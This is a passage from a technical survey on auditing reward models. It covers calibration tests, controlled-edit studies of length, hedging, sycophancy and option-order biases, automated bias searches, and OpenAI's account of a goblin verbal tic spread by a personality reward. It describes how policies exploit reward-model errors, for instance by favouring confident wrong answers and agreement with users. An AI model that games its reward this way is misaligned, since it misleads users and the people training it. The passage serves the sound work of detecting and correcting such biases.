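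Calibration within groups requires the stated chances to match the observed frequencies in each group separately:

E[y | g, p = v] = v

for every group g and every stated probability v. Multicalibration demands this, within a set tolerance, for a large collection of groups at once. The groups may overlap, so the same pair can count as one with a longer favourite, one on a medical question and one in which the favourite agrees with the user. It is close to the requirement that no feature should predict the reward error, but in terms of probabilities of winning.

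An auditor can achieve multicalibration by finding any combination of group and stated probability where the gap exceeds the tolerance, shifting the probabilities there by the gap, and repeating. Each shift lowers the Brier score by the squared gap times the share of pairs affected. In the example, moving the two groups from 70% to 60% and 80% lowers the score from 0.21 to 0.20. Since the score can't fall below zero, the process must end, provided the auditor ignores combinations with very few pairs.

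Comparing stated preferences with observed frequencies within groups takes many labels. Maia Polo and colleagues began with 47 yes-or-no features, which define 94 overlapping groups. With ten probability bins per group, there are 940 gaps between stated and observed preferences to check. If 1,000 pairs divide evenly, each bin in each group contains about 50, and an observed frequency near 70% has a standard error of 6.5 points. Many 10-point gaps would then be due to chance, and adjusting the probabilities to remove them would add error.

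The corrected probabilities must still be converted into scores before training, because training requires a score for each response and the groups describe pairs. This is easy in the length example, where subtracting about half a point from the longer response's score nearly removes both gaps. With many overlapping groups, there may be no single set of scores that reproduces all the corrected probabilities.

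### Measurements on pairs and ratings

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents WildReward, a reward model trained on what users write after receiving a response instead of on comparisons. A language model sorted these reactions into levels of satisfaction, which produced about 186,000 training examples. The reward is an expected satisfaction level between 1 and 4. Differences between these scores are not log-odds, so Peng and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the score margins on half of the test pairs and measured calibration on the other half. The pairs came from the "normal" level of RM-Bench, where paired responses often differ only subtly. WildReward's expected calibration error was 2.76%, against 8.81% for ArmoRM.

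An ECE of 2.76% after scaling is weaker evidence than it appears, because fitting a and b automatically makes average confidence equal accuracy on the fitting half, and the test half came from the same benchmark. The comparison with ArmoRM is informative only if Peng and colleagues fitted ArmoRM's margins in the same way. A separate result is better evidence that WildReward's margins contain information. Its accuracy was 87% on the roughly 50% of pairs with a margin above 0.2, compared with between 77% and 78.4% on all pairs for the two model sizes.

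The calibration test did not divide the pairs into groups. The larger WildReward model's accuracy falls from 78.4% on RM-Bench's normal pairs to 69.7% on its "hard" pairs, which test resistance to superficial cues such as length and style. A confidence curve fitted on the normal pairs would overestimate accuracy on the hard pairs unless the reward margins also shrank.

The OPRM study tested whether the model's confidence was accurate about the quality of individual responses. It divided ratings into three tiers (1–3 for bad, 4–6 for normal and 7–9 for good) and compared the model's confidence with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. On RewardBench, the base model, Qwen-2.5-32B, had an expected calibration error of 26.72%. Training on preference pairs reduced this to 10.62%, and adding quality labels reduced it to 5.18%. These results don't directly show whether responses given a 70%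 chance of being preferred win 70% of their comparisons. The best result also came from a model trained on the same three tiers as the test, so part of the improvement may come from learning where the tier boundaries lie.

Some work uses "calibration" for changes to the reward that involve no observed frequencies. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) first checked the reward by scoring 100 responses from the reference policy to each of 10 random prompts and plotting the scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points were far from the diagonal, and the distance varied by prompt. They then replaced each score with the share of reference responses it beats. This puts different prompts on a common scale but uses no human labels. A reward model that ranked responses purely by length would pass the check perfectly after this change and would still rank them by length.

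### Estimated chances of solving a problem

Process reward models score a solution step by step while a language model is still writing it. Developers often treat the score as the chance that the language model will reach the right answer. Park and colleagues tested this by stopping solutions at intermediate steps, having the same language model complete each one several times, and measuring the share of completions that were correct. That share is a trusted label that requires no human judgement.

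The experiments used six small language models from 2024 and early 2025, all scored by the same process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The questions came from MATH500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and from the harder AIME contests of 2024 and 2025.

| Model writing the solution | Solved, MATH500 | ECE, MATH500 | Solved, AIME | ECE, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.4% | 0.236 |
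| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 2.7% | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 9.3% | 0.401 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 8.9% | 0.355 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 7.8% | 0.476 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 14.1% | 0.508 |

The errors were mostly overestimates. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, overestimates made up 97% of the mean squared error. Calibration was much worse on AIME for five of the six models. Park and colleagues also conclude that weaker models get more inflated scores. This fits the MATH500 results, where the two Llama models that solved the fewest problems had the largest errors. But on AIME the strongest model had the largest error and the weakest had the smallest. Going by the figures, the average estimate on AIME was roughly 24% for Llama-3.2-1B and 65% for R1-Qwen-7B. Perhaps the stronger model's failed attempts look more convincing.

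Part of the problem is a missing input. A 7-billion-parameter model may complete a half-finished solution that defeats a much smaller one, but the process reward model isn't told which of them will continue. No single score can then be right for both. The error is harmless when the scores only rank several attempts by the same model, because ranking uses only their order. It matters when the score decides how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

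N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

A 99% chance of at least one correct answer takes 7 attempts if each attempt has a 50% chance of success, but 18 if the chance is 22.6%. When Park and colleagues used the reward model's raw scores to set the number of attempts by Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, the system made about one attempt per question and solved 22.8% of the questions. Making 64 attempts at every question and picking the best with the reward model solved 47.6%. After recalibration, the system solved 46.2% with 64% as many attempts as that. Some of the improvement came from using a deliberately low estimate of the chance of success, which the true chance should exceed nine times out of ten.

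Temperature scaling and two other ways of remapping the scores helped with models like Llama-3.2-1B, whose chances of success the reward model overestimated fairly uniformly, but these methods typically failed on AIME. Park and colleagues therefore retrained the reward model's output layer on solutions to 500 MATH questions, so that its corrections could depend on the kind of question and the stage of the solution. The expected calibration error for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME fell from 0.508 to 0.069, although the retraining used no AIME questions. For Llama-3.2-1B it fell from 0.236 to 0.004, but that model solved so few AIME problems that always predicting failure would have scored about as well.

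### Win rates between whole models

Calibration against whole-model win rates can expose a reward model's favour towards particular language models. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, took the human win rates from Chatbot Arena, where users' votes give each model an Elo rating. The expected win rate of model O against model R is

P(O) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance. To get the reward model's version, Zhu and colleagues scored both models' responses to the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, converted each score difference into a probability, and averaged the results. They call the gap between this average, P̂(O), and the human rate the mismatch degree:

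|P̂(O) − P(O)| / max(P(O), 1 − P(O)).

The model gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's Gemma 2 further trained on preferences, stood out as overvalued. When it was compared with GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch degree was 0.639 for the reward model Skywork, between 0.508 and 0.554 for three others, and 0.162 for the fifth, BTRM. Since the denominator of the mismatch degree is at least 0.5, a value of 0.639 means the two win rates differ by at least 32 percentage points. Other overvalued models had also gone through preference optimisation, which suggests that they had learned habits that reward models overrate.

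The mismatch can have other causes. Spreading out a reward model's scores pushes its win rates towards 0 or 100%, so the measure combines favouritism with overconfidence. Arena voters also have their own tastes and ask different questions from those in AlpacaEval. Zhu and colleagues note that Arena and AlpacaEval rank models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 98%, but similar rankings don't guarantee similar win rates. However, some reward models scored gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO above models with much higher Elo ratings, and overconfidence alone is unlikely to explain this.

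A single mismatch degree also hides differences between categories. For Skywork and the same two language models, the mismatch degree ranged from 0.322 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.894 on factual questions. If these figures compare each category with the language models' overall Elo ratings, some of the spread may reflect real differences in what those models are good at.

To correct the bias, Zhu and colleagues added a constant to every score of the overvalued model, choosing it so that the model's average win rate matched its win rate in human judgments. They then used the adjusted scores to label new pairs, and trained the reward model on those pairs. Skywork's accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions rose from 68.7% to 73.9%, while BTRM, which had the smallest mismatch, got slightly worse overall. Fitting a separate constant for each category raised Skywork's average RM-Bench accuracy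 to 72.3%, compared with 71.4% with a single constant.

Subtracting the same constant from all of a model's scores lowers its good and bad answers alike, and penalises any habit common in its writing. Emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in the preferred responses as in the rejected ones before the adjustment, and 0.61 times as often afterwards. The average win rate was closer to the human one, but the new labels favoured responses without emojis, and the win rates can't show whether people share that preference.

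### Biased labels and changing responses

A reward model can be calibrated in every group and still be biased if its labels are biased, like those of the hurried raters who favoured agreement with a false belief. In Peng and colleagues' dataset, users often complained when a language model refused a sensitive request, even if the refusal was right. Only 572 of these complaints needed correcting, about 0.3% of the dataset's final size. Without the corrections, the smaller WildReward model preferred the refusal in just 28.5% of test pairs where refusing was right, compared with 90.4% when trained on the corrected data. On harmless requests, where answering was right, its accuracy was 97.0% without the corrections and 72.0% with them. The uncorrected labels had pushed it towards favouring an answer to almost every request. A calibration test that used the same user reactions as its standard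 would have counted the unjustified complaints as correct.

Labels can distort the test even when they have no systematic bias. If random mistakes reverse 10% of labels, a response that should win 90% of the time appears to win only 82%, and a well-calibrated model looks overconfident. Taking the majority vote of three raters has the opposite effect. If each rater independently prefers response A with probability 70%, the majority prefers it 78% of the time, so a model calibrated to individual choices looks underconfident. The auditor has to decide whether the stated probability should predict one person's choice, a majority vote or a verified fact, and collect matching labels.

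Calibration can also disappear when the responses change. In the worked example, the errors cancelled because the favourite was longer in exactly half the pairs. If training made the policy write more long answers, and the favourite became the longer response in 90% of pairs, it would win 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 80% = 62% of the time, but the reward model would still predict 70%. A test on the original pairs would no longer apply to the new ones, even though the reward model and the raters' preferences had not changed.

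Calibration within groups gives some protection against changes in the mix of pairs. If the model's favourite wins 60% of the time when it is the longer response and 80% when it is the shorter, and the model predicts both rates correctly, it will stay calibrated under any mixture of the two groups as long as those rates hold. But optimisation can also change the responses within a group. A policy might learn to fill long answers with irrelevant citations that the reward model overrates, and longer favourites would then win less than 60% of the time. If the original pairs contained almost no such answers, the auditor could not have detected the error by dividing them into more groups.

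## Comparing responses that differ in one feature

In a controlled edit, the auditor changes one feature of a response, keeps the rest of the content fixed, and compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. This addresses two limitations of regression and calibration tests on natural responses, which can't separate features that nearly always occur together or show how the reward model would score a kind of answer missing from the audit distribution.

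Let y be the original response and y′ the edited one. Both answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in the learned reward cancels, and the edit changes the reward error by

e(y′) − e(y) = [r̂(y′) − r̂(y)] − [R(y′) − R(y)].

The reward model provides the first bracket. The second bracket normally requires trusted labels, but the auditor can choose an edit whose effect on the true reward is known in advance. Reordering the options in a question doesn't change which of them is right, so the true reward of a given answer stays the same and any change in its score is error. For other edits, the auditor knows only the direction of the effect. Replacing a correct date with a wrong one should lower a history answer's score, so a rise is an error regardless of the scale of the scores.

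If the auditor doesn't know how an edit affects the true reward, the edit shows only what the reward model responds to. A regression of scores on features has the same limitation. But the auditor can ask careful raters to compare the two versions, such as a reply with and without "Great question!", which is easier than judging how much compliments should count in general.

### When the edit changes something else

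Software can insert a fixed phrase into a response without changing anything else. But making a response more complex or more negative requires rewriting it. Auditors usually use a language model for this, which tends to change other features too.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give an example with a film review full of spelling mistakes. They asked GPT-4o to change only whether the review started with a vowel. The rewrite started with "Great" instead of "It", as requested, but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. The reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Someone comparing these two versions would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, when the reward model was evidently responding to the spelling.

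The remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. When GPT-4o restored the initial vowel, the review again started with "It", but the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. The two rewrites differ in their first letter but share the corrected spelling, so comparing their scores correctly gives an effect of zero for the initial vowel.

Let z = 1 if a response has the feature and z = 0 if it doesn't, and let Re(y, z) be the rewrite of y that gives the feature the value z. For each response that has the feature, RATE computes

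r̂(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r̂(Re(y, 0)),

and for each response that lacks it,

r̂(Re(y, 1)) − r̂(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Both formulas subtract the score without the feature from the score with it, and neither uses the score of the original response. Averaging this difference over all responses estimates the feature's average effect. The average can differ between responses that originally had the feature and those that lacked it, and an auditor may care more about one group. For example, if the reference policy rarely uses a feature, the effect of adding it to responses that lack it better indicates what the policy could gain.

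To see why the error cancels, suppose that the learned reward is f(z) + g(s), where s stands for side features such as spelling. For a response that has the feature, comparing the original with a single rewrite gives

[f(1) + g(s)] − [f(0) + g(s′)],

where s′ is the spelling after the rewrite. The result is the effect of the feature, f(1) − f(0), plus an unwanted g(s) − g(s′). With two rewrites the unwanted part becomes g(s″) − g(s′), where s″ is the spelling after the second rewrite. Both now come from the rewriter, and if it treats spelling the same way in both directions, the difference averages zero.

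The argument assumes that the rewriter's side changes don't depend on the direction of the edit, and that their effect on the reward adds to that of the feature. The first assumption is reasonable for spelling and the first letter of a review, but much less so for length. A language model asked to lengthen an answer will probably add examples and caveats, and when asked to shorten the result it will probably remove them. The two rewrites then differ in examples and caveats as well as length, so the second rewrite doesn't cancel the effect of those additions. The auditor therefore measures the effect of length as this rewriter adds it. Reber and colleagues accept something close to this, since they treat the wording of the instruction as part of the definition of the feature.

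Reber and colleagues tested the double rewrite in two settings where the true effect should be about zero. In the first, they added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they misspelled more words, the simple comparison of averages and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double rewrite stayed near zero. In the second, they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and selected reviews so that length was increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. The double rewrite again showed almost no effect of length at any level of correlation. The single rewrite stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, and the comparison of averages was badly wrong. These tests show that the double rewrite doesn't show effects that aren't there, but they are less informative about how accurately it measures an effect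 that exists.

On real reward models, comparing averages gave much larger estimates than RATE for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller estimates for the effect of sentiment. The company NCSOFT developed one of these models to correct several biases in another, FsfairX, including its bias towards length. By RATE's estimate, the correction achieved less than it seemed to, and it may have introduced a penalty for complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" reported for reward models may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. That conclusion is less secure than the result for spelling, because of the problem with rewriting for length. The method is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

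### Questions with known answers

Auditors can avoid much of the uncertainty about the true reward by editing answers they know to be right or wrong. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose models share a training procedure but start from different pretrained models. One of the three led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

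To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B make 100 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same language model then rewrote each correct solution to be two to three times as long, averaging 477 words, with the same final answer. They then measured how often a reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. An unbiased model would do so equally often for the original and longer versions of the correct solution.

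| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa does no better than chance when the two solutions are of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for the longer answer, not skill at mathematics. The four newer models have the opposite bias. They usually pick the correct solution, but less often when it is padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the newer models' training data, which developers curated to remove the preference for length, perhaps overcorrecting. That is plausible, but the finished models being compared also differ in many other ways.

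A 477-word solution to a school problem may really be worse than a 171-word one, so the design allows a reward model to mark padding down by any amount, provided that the padded solution still scores above a wrong one. A more serious worry is that a fairly weak language model produced the expansion in a single rewrite, and may have added mistakes to the reasoning while keeping the final number. Those mistakes could justify some of the lost points.

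The edits also gave a different result from natural responses. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of request, longer responses tended to get higher scores from all five reward models. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the four models that gave lower scores to verbose mathematics. This may be because the longer responses contain more of what people asked for. The correlations also pool responses to different prompts, and scores are not comparable across prompts. An auditor who relied on these correlations would have looked for a bias towards length in four models that are biased against it, at least on mathematics.

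#### Hedged answers

For hedging, the edit is a fixed phrase. "The answer is 12" becomes "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12", so no rewriter is involved and the content stays the same. Let C be a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U the added uncertainty. For a reward model that is competent at the task, Fein and colleagues set the ideal order as

r̂(C) ≥ r̂(C+U) ≥ r̂(I+U) ≥ r̂(I).

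A direct correct answer should score highest and a direct wrong answer lowest, with the hedged answers in between.

Across four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, hedging the correct answer reduced how often it scored higher than the wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The reduction ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

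The reward models also usually failed to score hedged wrong answers above confident wrong ones. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher in just 2.4% of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers, but it favoured the confident error on the other three sets. The other four models favoured the confident error on all four sets.

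The consequences for training follow from a short calculation. Suppose a policy's answer is right with probability p. Let a = r̂(C) − r̂(C+U) be what hedging costs when the answer is right, and b = r̂(I+U) − r̂(I) what it gains when the answer is wrong. Hedging changes the expected reward by

(1 − p)·b − p·a.

If a and b are both positive, as the ideal order implies apart from ties, hedging raises the expected reward whenever p is below b/(a + b). When a = b, this means whenever the policy is more likely to be wrong than right. If b is negative while a is positive, hedging lowers the expected reward at every value of p, so training favours a confident tone even for answers that are almost certainly wrong.

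On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B penalised hedging almost regardless of whether it could identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly. It scored the direct correct answer above its hedged version 99.7% of the time where it had ranked them correctly, and 98.6% of the time where it had not.

A related test added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label scored highest. A good reward model would favour the high label mostly on questions it gets right. The rank correlation between the favoured label and the reward model's correctness was 0.35 for the best model, Skywork-Llama-8B, and very close to zero for DeBERTa.

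#### A user's suggestion and the order of options

The next edit changes only the prompt. Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, by adding a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They used only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest without a suggestion. If the suggestion has no effect, agreement with it should be 0% when it is wrong and 100% when it is right.

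| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B shows the clearest pattern. It nearly always follows the user when the user is correct, and it also follows an incorrect user more than half the time on questions it can answer correctly on its own.

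The figures for DeBERTa are harder to interpret. It had originally scored the right answer highest on every one of these questions, but after the user endorsed that answer, it scored it highest only 60.2% of the time, which sycophancy cannot explain. Some of DeBERTa's original successes were presumably lucky, and almost any change to the prompt would have reordered its scores. The same instability must contribute to its 63.3% agreement with wrong suggestions. To estimate this effect, the auditor could add an irrelevant remark of similar length to the prompt, count how many answers change, and subtract that number.

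The order of answer options does not affect the true reward, so a test for order bias needs no judgement about the right response. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D of multiple-choice questions. On the mathematics set, accuracy varied between positions with a standard deviation of 27.7 points for DeBERTa and 7.6 for Skywork-Llama-8B. They also listed the options in an ordinary sentence and compared accuracy when the correct one came first with accuracy when it came last. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models generally favoured the first. The size of the gap depended heavily on the subject. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it was 24.3 points on mathematics, 1.8 on MMLU and zero on a set of reasoning tasks, so an audit that used only the reasoning tasks would have missed this bias.

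#### A style test without edits

Fein and colleagues also examined whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models, using 4,800 natural responses by 24 language models to real user requests. They measured each response's probability per byte under one language model and subtracted the median of the same measure under nine others. A high value means the text is unusually typical of that one model. They then correlated this value with the learned reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size across the ten language models, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4.

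Fein and colleagues describe this as contamination of the reward by style. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because they did not hold answer quality fixed. Text typical of a strong language model may score well because strong models write better answers. A controlled test would compare an answer's score before and after another model paraphrases it, with a second paraphrase to cancel out the changes that the paraphrasing model tends to make to any text.

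Apart from the style test, nearly all of these measurements use questions with a verifiable answer. The paper also reports an attempt to remove the biases by deleting directions from the reward models' internal states, which worked better for length and hedging than for sycophancy.

### Biases that nobody has named

A controlled edit requires the auditor to think of the feature first. Most auditors would think of length, hedging and flattery, but a reward model may also respond to features they would not think to check. Several groups worked on automating the search in 2026. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases and refine them over repeated rounds. The search recovered known biases and found new ones. For example, Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured responses with redundant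 spacing and responses with invented content. The paper also gives evidence that refining hypotheses over several generations works better than producing many at once and keeping the best.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model as its own adversary to expose its failures, so they also avoid the need for a handwritten list of features.

*RewardExplainer*, from September 2026, relies on controlled edits to find biases. It trains a language model, the explainer, to look at two responses and name features that may have led a given reward model to score one above the other. The search then has four steps.

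1. Sample 50 pairs of responses for which human preferences are available, and score both responses in each pair with the reward model.
2. Have the explainer propose features that are more pronounced in the higher-scoring response, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".
3. Test each proposal by editing in both directions. A language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, whose score should rise, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, whose score should fall.
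4. Keep a feature only if it passes both edits and comes from a pair where the reward model disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5 then merges and filters what remains.

To keep the edits small, a language model first checks that the feature is clearly present in one response and weaker or absent in the other. It marks phrases of at most five words that show this difference, and the editing model makes its edits around those phrases.

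Testing in both directions partly protects against the problem that RATE addresses. If the editing model polishes everything it touches, both edited responses score higher. The response with the feature added would pass for the wrong reason, but the one with the feature removed would fail because its score should have fallen. However, any change in the expected direction counts as a success, no matter how small. If irrelevant edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of useless proposals would pass both tests.

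That figure gives context for the measured pass rates. After training on feedback from such edits, the explainers' proposals passed both tests 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Proposals from GPT-4o, without this training, passed 35% to 38% of the time, and those from an earlier method that picks from a fixed list of attributes passed 19% to 23% of the time. The training helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed.

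An edit can also pass because it improves the response. In one example in *RewardExplainer*, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the weaker reply says that cattle have wings or the ability to fly but can't fly naturally. The proposed feature is answering directly before giving context. The editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the new sentence also gave a muddled reply a clear, correct answer, which a good reward model should reward. Language-model judges rated the quality of such edits above 9 out of 10 on average.

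The comparison with human preferences in the fourth step is meant to remove features that deserve their reward. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, six candidates survived:

| Candidate bias | What the response does |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the same content at greater length |
| Polished prestige style | Uses more formal or technical wording |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates details that the user supplied |
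| Scope broadening | Adds neighbouring topics that nobody asked about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Uses more definite wording, such as "should" for "can" |
| Quantified uncertainty | Adds precise-looking ranges or confidence levels |

Disagreement with a human over the same pair is fairly weak evidence of bias, though. Suppose the reward model scores the wrong response two points higher, and the proposed feature accounts for 0.2 of those points. The feature passes the test, even though the wrong response would still be well ahead without it. A stricter rule would keep a feature only if removing it reversed the ranking. The human may also have chosen carelessly. Another reason for caution is that the list of features the reward model favours includes both firmer wording and explicit statements of uncertainty. Both could be true of different kinds of response, but 50 pairs are too few to establish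 where each applies.

Retraining provides a further check. In *RewardExplainer*, GPT-4o added each candidate feature to responses that people had rejected, and a second call confirmed that the preferred response was still better. The reward model was then trained on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, while a copy was trained on ordinary pairs only. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial tricks, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2% to 78.7%, but the copy reached 76.2%, so training on ordinary pairs alone produced most of the gain. The targeted pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where the model improved from 69.0% to 74.5% and the copy reached only 70.1%. For a newer Skywork model, the targeted pairs added less than half a point on either test. Some of the six candidates therefore seem to correspond to real errors in RM-Mistral-7B, though the results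 don't show which.

### OpenAI's goblins

In 2025 and 2026, a bias that nobody had thought to test for affected the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced it. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

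Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality could explain the concentration on their own, since they asked for playful language and an enjoyment of the world's strangeness. But mentions had been increasing from one release to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended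 to score the outputs with either word higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

That figure is the percentage of datasets, not the percentage of responses with goblins that scored higher, and it does not measure how much higher they scored. OpenAI does not state the number of datasets, but there must be at least 21, because no smaller number can give 76.2%. With 21 datasets, the figure corresponds to 16. If the words made no difference and each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more out of 21 would come out positive about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

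The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was active, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions in both settings during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favours playful outputs, some of which contain the tic, so the policy produces the tic more often. Some of these outputs then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts, and this makes the next model more likely to produce the tic in every setting. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 did find many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

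OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, the company added an instruction never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

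An audit of this reward in the setting it was designed for might well have found no problem. A playful, nerdy personality should arguably mention a goblin occasionally, and people who had chosen that personality might have agreed with the higher scores. The error became obvious only when the habit appeared in responses to users who had not asked for it.

The comparison that identified the reward held the task fixed but used the policy's outputs unedited. Outputs with goblins probably differed from the others in many ways. They may have contained more jokes and more metaphors of every kind, which the Nerdy reward was meant to encourage. The reward might therefore have responded to the word itself, to metaphors about creatures, or to a playful tone that accompanied goblins. OpenAI concludes that it gave especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures, which is more specific than the comparison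 can establish.

The distinction hardly matters for predicting the effect of training, which makes a word more common if outputs containing it score higher, whatever the reason. It does matter for choosing a fix. To settle it, a researcher could replace "a little goblin in the code" with "a little glitch in the code", change nothing else, and score both versions with the Nerdy reward, then test the reverse by inserting goblins into outputs that have none. If adding the word raised the score and removing it lowered the score, the reward had a narrow fault, and filtering out the word would mostly fix it. If the scores did not change, the reward favoured a broader style, and a policy trained on it without goblins could have developed some other verbal habit. The raccoons and pigeons suggest something broader than a single word. Removing the reward works in either case, whereas a filter catches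 only the creatures on its list.

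## Measuring bias after optimisation

Regressions, calibration checks and controlled edits usually examine responses collected before optimisation. Best-of-N sampling and training favour the responses with the highest learned reward. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so overrated responses are more common among the selected responses than in the original set. A reward model that seems accurate on ordinary responses can therefore be inaccurate on the selected ones.

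### How random error becomes positive error

Suppose the true reward R and the error e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that no feature of a response predicts the error. A regression audit would then find nothing wrong. The learned reward r̂ = R + e has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the response selected by best-of-16 has an expected learned reward of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5.

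Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula that divides this score between quality and error. With zero means, it is

E[R | r̂] = r̂ · Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(e)).

The two variances are equal here, so on average half of the winner's score is error. The error averages zero over the 16 candidates but about 1.25 for the winner. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's expected score is about 4.6, of which 2.3 is error.

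Selection still raises the expected true reward from 0 to 1.25, though selecting by the true reward would have raised it to 1.77. An auditor who knew the variances could halve every score to make the winner's score an accurate forecast of its quality, but this would not change which response wins.

Selection can also turn differences in noise into a systematic preference. Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for half of the candidates and 1 for the other half, although both halves are equally good and have an average error of zero. Best-of-16 selection then picks a candidate from the noisier half about 75% of the time. Averaging several reward models reduces only the errors they do not share.

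### What training does to any feature

Training with a KL penalty has a similar effect, which a covariance describes. Let z be any feature of a response, such as its length, and let E_ref be an average over the reference policy's responses to one prompt. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(r̂/β), so its average of z is

E_π[z] = E_ref[z · exp(r̂/β)] / E_ref[exp(r̂/β)].

When β is large compared with the spread of the scores, exp(r̂/β) is close to 1 + r̂/β. Substituting this and dropping terms in 1/β² gives

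E_π[z] ≈ E_ref[z] + (E_ref[z · r̂] − E_ref[z] · E_ref[r̂])/β = E_ref[z] + Cov(r̂, z)/β.

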